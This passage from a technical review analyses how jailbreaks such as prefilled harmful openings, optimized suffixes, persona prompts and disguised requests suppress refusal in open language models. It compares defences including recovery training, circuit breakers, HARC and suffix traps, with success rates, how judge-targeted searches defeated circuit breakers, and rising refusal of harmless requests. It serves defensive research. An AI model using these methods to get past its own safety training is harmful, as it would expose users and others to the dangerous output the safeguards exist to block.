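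A prompt that demands a certain kind of first token weakens the refusal signal, much as a prefix search does. The user here isn't trying to bypass refusal, so a suffix search may be exploiting an effect that ordinary instructions can also produce. However, a one-letter answer reveals much less than a full one, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have gone on to explain its choice.

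Epifantsev and colleagues think that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal opener rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had little effect. But probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of the letters raises that of other tokens.

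The order of the layers also suggests that competition isn't the full explanation. The refusal signal was already low at layer 11, but the correct letter became likely only at layers 15 to 18, and the disabled heads were mostly in layers 24 to 31. Later layers can't change earlier ones at the same token, so the instruction must have weakened the refusal signal before the correct letter became likely. The evidence is specific to Llama. On Qwen 3 8B, the difference in the refusal signal was weak, and disabling heads didn't restore refusal.

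### Whether the harm signal survives

Ball and colleagues conclude that effective jailbreaks usually lower a model's perception of harm, but Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the harm signal stays strong. Arditi and colleagues note that their suffix greatly reduced the refusal signal, which conflicts with earlier work that found suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harm. Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate the results by attack and by measurement position.

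Neither a suffix nor a prefill can change the vectors at the request's own tokens, because both come after the request. A researcher who measures harmfulness at those tokens will still find the signal, while one who measures it at the last template token may conclude that the suffix erased it. Roleplay text can also come before the request, so it can affect both positions. A rewritten request replaces the original tokens.

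*HARC* compares three more kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. It measures the harm signal at the end of the user's message and the refusal signal at the template tokens. The table combines its results with those above.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal in the user's message | Signal at the template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | Unchanged by construction | Unchanged by construction |
| Optimized suffix | Unchanged by construction at the request's tokens | Refusal signal near the harmless level |
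| Roleplay scenario | Mostly kept | Mostly lost |
| Persona prompt | Kept | Refusal signal low |
| Request rewritten by another model | Low | Refusal signal present |
| Request hidden in code | Low | Refusal signal low |

As in the roleplay results, the persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal while harm was still represented. Hiding the request in code seems to stop the model from representing the harm at all. The success of the rewritten requests is harder to explain, because the refusal signal was active. The signal may have been too weak to cause a refusal, or the measurement at one late layer may have missed what determined the outcome. The rewriting may also have made the requests less harmful, in which case a lower harm signal would be accurate.

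Rewording a harmful request doesn't always hide the harm from the model. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from a model's own harm signal and tested it on harmful requests reworded to be persuasive. On Qwen 2, the detector classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The harm signal must therefore still have been present in Qwen 2 for many of these requests.

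Ball and colleagues' measure of harm perception probably also captures refusal. They measured harm at the end of the user's message, where the activations may already reflect whether the model will refuse. They checked their harm direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions, but adding a refusal direction does that too. When they computed the direction from all the message's tokens instead, the jailbreaks still lowered the harm signal, but by less in every model except MPT 7B. Jailbreaks therefore do seem to reduce harm perception, though by less than the original measurement suggests.

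The harm signal can also return once the model starts answering. *HARC* reports strong harm and refusal signals in the model's activations as it writes harmful answers to the persona prompt and the rewritten requests. The paper concludes that the model detects the harm in its answer too late to stop writing it.

A simpler explanation is that harmful text produces a high harm reading whether or not the model evaluates what it is writing. Kwon found that the reading at the start of an answer depended heavily on the answer's opening words. It was 2.80 without a prefill, 0.22 after "Sure, here is" and −0.82 after a harmless opening that promised a fun fact, although the request was equally harmful each time. *HARC* also took each attack's reading at the token where it was highest, which favours strong signals. Researchers could test the simpler explanation by giving a base model the same harmful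 answers. If the base model's readings were just as high, the chat model's high readings would be weak evidence that it had noticed a reason to refuse.

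## Training models to refuse later in a response

If prefilling works because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, training a model to refuse after a harmful opening should make prefilling fail. It should also weaken optimized suffixes, to the extent that they work by producing a compliant opening. Both predictions held for Llama 2. But while the training almost eliminated successful prefilling, suffixes kept 29% to 50% of their original success rate, so suffixes probably do more than change the opening.

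"Deep" safety training usually means that a model can still refuse many tokens into a harmful answer. Some researchers also use the word for models whose internal signals of harm and refusal are hard to suppress, or for models that reason about a request before answering. A model can have one of these properties without the others, so each defence below has to be assessed separately.

### Returning to a refusal after a harmful start

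Ordinary safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. In the extreme case, the model would never produce that token itself but would always complete the harmful answer if given it.

Qi and colleagues designed recovery examples to make the later tokens less likely too. Each example contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer y, and a refusal z. Training minimizes

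−log p(z | x, y₁ … yₖ)

so the model learns to break off and refuse. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is incoherent. In one example, the first step of some instructions runs straight into "I cannot fulfill your request". Ordinary training data lacks such sudden switches, and because the model doesn't expect them, they should produce a strong training signal.

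Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on examples built from 256 harmful requests. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to keep the rest of its behaviour stable. The table gives attack success rates in percent. HEx-PHI, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens, HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
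| 40 prefilled tokens, HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Worst of many samples, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Worst of many samples, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The training examples came from a jailbroken Llama 2 and the prefilled text in the test came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the model didn't just memorize particular harmful openings. The attack in the last two rows leaves the request unchanged, samples answers under dozens of randomness settings, and keeps the most harmful one. Random sampling can avoid an opening refusal by luck, but after recovery training the model may still refuse at later tokens.

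Qi and colleagues compared the new model only with the original, so the improvement might have come from extra safety data of any kind. Lyu and colleagues added a control that used the same safety data. Prefilling 25 tokens still succeeded 75.3% of the time after further training on ordinary refusals, but only 3.8% of the time after training on refusals that followed a harmful opening. The position of the refusal in the training examples therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

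Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, a judge preferred the original model's answers to an older OpenAI model's 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time. AlpacaEval is a poor measure of how a model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the ones a more cautious model is most likely to refuse.

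### Protecting only the opening

The shallow-training account also makes a prediction about fine-tuning. If refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, then protecting those tokens should preserve it even when someone fine-tunes the model on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving each token in the fine-tuning data a weight

w = 2σ(−β log [p_new ÷ p_original])

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely than it was originally. A larger β makes it shrink faster. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 if β is 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.89 if β is 0.1, the value for all tokens after the fifth.

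Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers to 88.9%. The share was 4.6% with the extra protection for the first five tokens and 86.2% with the weak setting for every token, so protecting the opening clearly made the difference. Reaching 4.6% also required a gradual start to the fine-tuning; without one, the share was 29.1%.

This defence works only when the developer controls the fine-tuning, for example through a paid service. It also preserves only the refusal at the opening of a response and does not teach the model to refuse later. Recovery training gave some protection against ordinary fine-tuning too, but fine-tuning on the same harmful examples still raised the share of harmful answers to 55.2%.

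### Why suffixes kept more of their effect

After recovery training, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded on 2.8% of the HEx-PHI requests, so h, the chance of harm after a compliant opening, was about 0.03 for those openings. If a suffix only made the model open that way, at most about 3% of the answers would be harmful. The suffixes succeeded on 18.4% of the same requests, so they must have raised h or produced openings after which the model was less likely to recover.

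The evidence on attention suggests how a suffix could raise h. Suffixes weaken the refusal signal at the template tokens, and many of them make prefilling more effective. The recovery examples had no suffixes, so the model learned to stop while that signal was intact and may not have learned to stop when the signal is weakened.

The wording of the opening could also matter. Recovery examples start with the text of a harmful answer, while the suffix search targets "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model might respond differently to these two openings, much as Llama 3 often stopped after the standard phrase but continued after others.

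The tests also favoured the suffixes. Qi and colleagues ran a new suffix search against each model, repeated it ten times and averaged the three most successful runs, but they used the same prefilled text for both models. Because the search can adjust to a defence, suffixes should keep more of their effect than fixed text. The suffixes had one disadvantage, which was that Llama 2's safety-focused system prompt was in place for them but not for prefilling.

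Researchers could separate these explanations by prefilling the openings that successful suffixes produce, with and without the suffix in the prompt. If the model gave harmful answers only when the suffix was present, the change in the prompt's signals would be responsible. If it gave them either way, recovery training would have missed those openings.

Training against suffixes also seems to give partial protection against prefilling. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) compared a Mistral 7B chat model with R2D2, a version trained against GCG. GCG succeeded 88.7% of the time on the chat model and 7.8% on R2D2, while prefilling succeeded 95.0% of the time on the chat model and 46.9% on R2D2. The models also differ in the rest of their training, so the comparison is rough. Still, training against either attack seems to help against the other,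 though less than against the attack it targets, as we would expect if refusal depends both on signals from the prompt and on how the answer opens.

### Harmful text in the middle of an answer

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues, who had shown that harmful text could also redirect a model after a refusal had begun, trained models to recover at any point. For each training refusal, their program tries inserting a harmful passage at 32 random positions and picks the one from which the model seems least likely to recover. It ranks the positions by

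margin = H − R

where H is the average log-probability per token of the passage's harmful continuation, and R is the same average for the likeliest of four short refusals. If each harmful token has a probability of 0.5 and each refusal token 0.1, the margin is 1.6. If both probabilities are 0.4, it is 0. The program chooses the position with the largest margin and trains the model to refuse from there.

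The table shows success rates in percent on Llama 2 7B Chat after three kinds of further training. The column headings give the length of the harmful text in tokens.

| Further training | Prefilled, 25 | Prefilled, 100 | Inserted, 25 | Inserted, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Refusals after the worst insertion | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

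Recovery training prevented about three quarters of the 25-token insertions that would otherwise have succeeded. This is better transfer than Lyu and colleagues suggest when they conclude that recovery training transfers poorly to insertions and that depth alone is an incomplete goal. The protection weakened with length, however. The training examples contained 50 harmful tokens, and prefilling 100 tokens succeeded more than five times as often as prefilling 25.

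After training on insertions, a 100-token insertion succeeded only 5.9% of the time, but prefilling 100 tokens succeeded 21.2% of the time. If the model had learned to detect harmful text wherever it appeared, the two rates should have been closer. An inserted passage usually follows part of a refusal, so the model may have learned to resume a refusal from earlier in its answer. Prefilled text contains no refusal to resume. On Gemma 2 9B, training on insertions even gave weaker protection against prefilling than recovery training did, with 25-token prefills succeeding 13.8% of the time compared with 7.1%.

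The method also did well against optimized suffixes. On 200 HarmBench requests, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. This looks better than the result for recovery examples, but the two tests used different requests and ran GCG differently. The baseline was also the original model, so we can't tell whether the same amount of ordinary refusal training would have worked as well.

### Disrupting harmful representations

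Recovery examples teach a model which words to write next. Circuit breakers instead change the internal vectors that the model computes while it writes harmful text. Let v_old be such a vector in the original model and v_new the vector that the retrained model computes for the same text. On harmful answers, training minimizes

max(0, cos(v_new, v_old))

and on ordinary conversations it minimizes

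‖v_new − v_old‖

The first quantity reaches zero when the new vector is perpendicular to the old one. Later layers then no longer receive the information they would have used to continue the harmful answer. The second quantity preserves the model's other computations. Training begins with all the weight on the first quantity and ends with equal weight on both.

Training a model with circuit breakers prevents harm late in an answer, but the model may start producing nonsense partway through a harmful answer instead of refusing.

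Zou and colleagues removed the user's request from the harmful training examples because the request would also have activated the model's existing refusal mechanism. The model therefore learns to respond to the harmful answer itself. They argued that this makes the defense independent of the attack, since a model has to represent harmful text to write it, whichever jailbreak is used.

Their first results supported the argument. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3% and that of GCG from 44.5% to 2.5%, a relative drop of about 95% for each attack. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, hardly changed (8.05 before and 8.00 after).

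But the GCG figure came from a search that targeted an affirmative prefix. Geisler and colleagues later targeted a judge score instead, which raised success from 2% to 50% on a favourable subset of requests. Their result showed that the defended model could still write harmful answers to some prompts.

Zou and colleagues had also tried a more powerful search, which adjusts the model's input vectors directly instead of choosing real tokens, but it succeeded only 9.6% of the time. Such attacks usually aim for a fixed text. The two studies' rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of target limited the earlier attacks more than the strength of the search did.

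The failure also weakens the claim that the defence doesn't depend on the attack. Some prompts may lead the model to write harmful text using vectors unlike those in the training examples, which training would have left unchanged. Or the disruption may come too late, after the model has written enough for a judge to count the answer as harmful. Comparing the original and defended models' vectors during successful attacks would help distinguish these explanations. Similar vectors would mean that the prompt had avoided the circuit breaker, while perpendicular ones would mean that the circuit breaker had worked too late or too weakly. In either case, the result for prefilling would stand, because the prompt there contains nothing that could change how the model represents its answer.

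### Strengthening the harm and refusal signals

Circuit breakers disrupt whatever a model computes during a harmful answer. *HARC* targets the two signals that jailbreaks can separate, harmfulness and refusal. The method, also called HARC, measures a, the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and b, the cosine between the activation at the template tokens and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, training minimizes

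max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

where m is the minimum strength that each signal should reach. For a harmless request, it minimizes max(0, a) + max(0, b), which discourages both. The method applies the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Other terms train explicit refusals and preserve the model's answers to harmless requests.

The formula raises each signal separately and doesn't require one to cause the other. But the two directions became more alike in the layers the method trained, so some coupling did result.

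The table gives the average success rate of four attacks that disguise or reword a request, and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests that sound risky. All figures are percentages.

| Further training | Llama 3.1 8B, attacks | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless refused | Qwen 2.5 7B, attacks | Qwen 2.5 7B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary refusals | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
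| Preference pairs | 6.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 16.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0 | 11.3 | 50.9 | 5.7 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

The rows for HARC and ordinary refusals are the most informative to compare because both methods used the same training data. HARC stopped more attacks and refused far fewer harmless requests. Training on preference pairs stopped slightly more attacks on Llama than HARC did, but the model then refused almost half of the harmless requests. The low refusal rate for circuit breakers is weaker evidence because Zou and colleagues included XSTest in their original training data.

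Circuit breakers barely worked on Qwen 2.5, possibly because one of their two losses overwhelmed the other. The first loss is a cosine, which doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, while the second is a distance, which grows with it. Ma and colleagues had this problem with X-Boundary, a related defence that mixes the same two kinds of loss. The vectors were about 18 times as long in Qwen 3 8B as in Llama 3.1 8B, and the distance term overwhelmed the cosine term until they rescaled it. If the same thing happened with Qwen 2.5, the poor result is due more to the settings than to the method.

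These results are evidence about the strength of internal signals, not about refusal late in an answer, because none of the four attacks was a prefill or an optimized suffix, and 32 tokens is still close to the start of an answer. Training the signals only in the prompt or only in the answer lowered attack success about as much as training them in both. The added benefit of training them in both was mainly fewer refusals of harmless requests.

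HARC did little against requests hidden in code. On Llama, their success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, while the rate for requests rewritten by another model fell from 47.0% to 6.0%. HARC strengthens recognition that the model already has, but a request hidden in code activates neither signal at the end of the prompt. The paper suggests including such requests when computing the directions, which might help with known disguises but not necessarily with new ones.

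### Deciding before the answer starts

Ma and colleagues did the opposite of recovery training by having their models decide whether to comply or refuse before replying. The models write two lines before each reply, one about the user's intent and one with the decision.

The researchers know which conversations they built from harmful requests, so they can use a simple training reward. A model gets 1 if its final decision matches the known label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. If the reward didn't require a reply, the model could get it by writing "refuse" and stopping. No judge model reads the reply, so judge errors can't distort this version of the training.

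After training, Qwen 3 8B's average share of safe replies in multi-turn attacks rose from 46.1% to 93.4%. The trained models remained less safe against conversations written by human attackers, where the share rose from 22.3% to 75.2% on Qwen and from 38.0% to 58.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. The training also made both models refuse far more harmless requests that sound risky. On XSB, a test made up of such requests, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 15.6% to 56.8% and Llama's from 30.0% to 54.4%.

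Writing a decision seems to matter more than reasoning about the request. In a version of the method that used a judge as the reward, removing the decision line made Llama less safe on every test, and less safe than the untrained model against human-written attacks. Removing the line about the user's intent reduced safety much less. That line is only a minimal form of reasoning, so longer deliberation could still help. But Pathmanathan and Huang's models, which had learned to reason about safety at length, still occasionally gave unsafe answers to requests they usually handled safely.

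Ma and colleagues also tested whether a model's decision controls its reply. When they forced untrained models to write "comply", most of the protection disappeared. Trained models stayed much safer after the same forced decision, and one version of Llama was almost as safe as it was without the forcing. Training had therefore changed the replies too, even though the reward depended on the decision.

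They then forced a decision to refuse and prefilled the start of a harmful reply after it. In the untrained models, a few prefilled tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama lost its protection gradually as the prefilled text grew. The trained Qwen did only slightly better than its untrained version, and for longer passages the two were about equally unsafe. So a model can assess a request and correctly decide to refuse, but its protection can still depend on the first few tokens after that decision. This matters less in a chat service where users can't write any part of the answer than in an open model, where anyone can.

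### Whether the attacks took the defence into account

Qi and colleagues adapted their attack by searching for new prompts on the defended model, but they kept the standard affirmative prefix as the search target. Recovery training teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening, so the prefix should now be a worse predictor of a successful attack than before. A search with a better target might therefore exceed the remaining 18% to 19% success rate, as happened with circuit breakers. Qi and colleagues also say that their methods may fail against future adaptive attacks.

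The other defences faced attacks that were less adapted to them. Zou and colleagues used fixed attack prompts to choose the settings for circuit breakers. Lyu and colleagues trained on the worst of 32 insertion positions but tested on random ones, which should be easier to resist. Ma and colleagues replayed conversations written in advance, so the attacker couldn't respond to a refusal, and they list adaptive attackers as an open problem. *HARC* reports no tests against attacks designed around its method, but it does report that fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples can undo the defence.

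*Snare* builds its defence around the attacker's search instead of the model's refusals. It trains a model so that suffixes containing certain rare tokens score well in a search for an affirmative prefix but seldom produce a harmful answer. If such a suffix does succeed, the rare tokens make the attack detectable. The paper reports that average attack success fell from 53% to 1%, but the 1% excludes successes detectable by these tokens. With them included, the rate was 8.3%.

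*Snare* also reports that the defence holds up against adaptive attackers. But its traps lie in the affirmative-prefix loss, and a search guided by a judge score would optimize a different quantity. A low success rate could mean that the traps misled the search, while the model is still as likely as before to finish a harmful answer. Prefilling the defended model would test this directly, because it involves no search.
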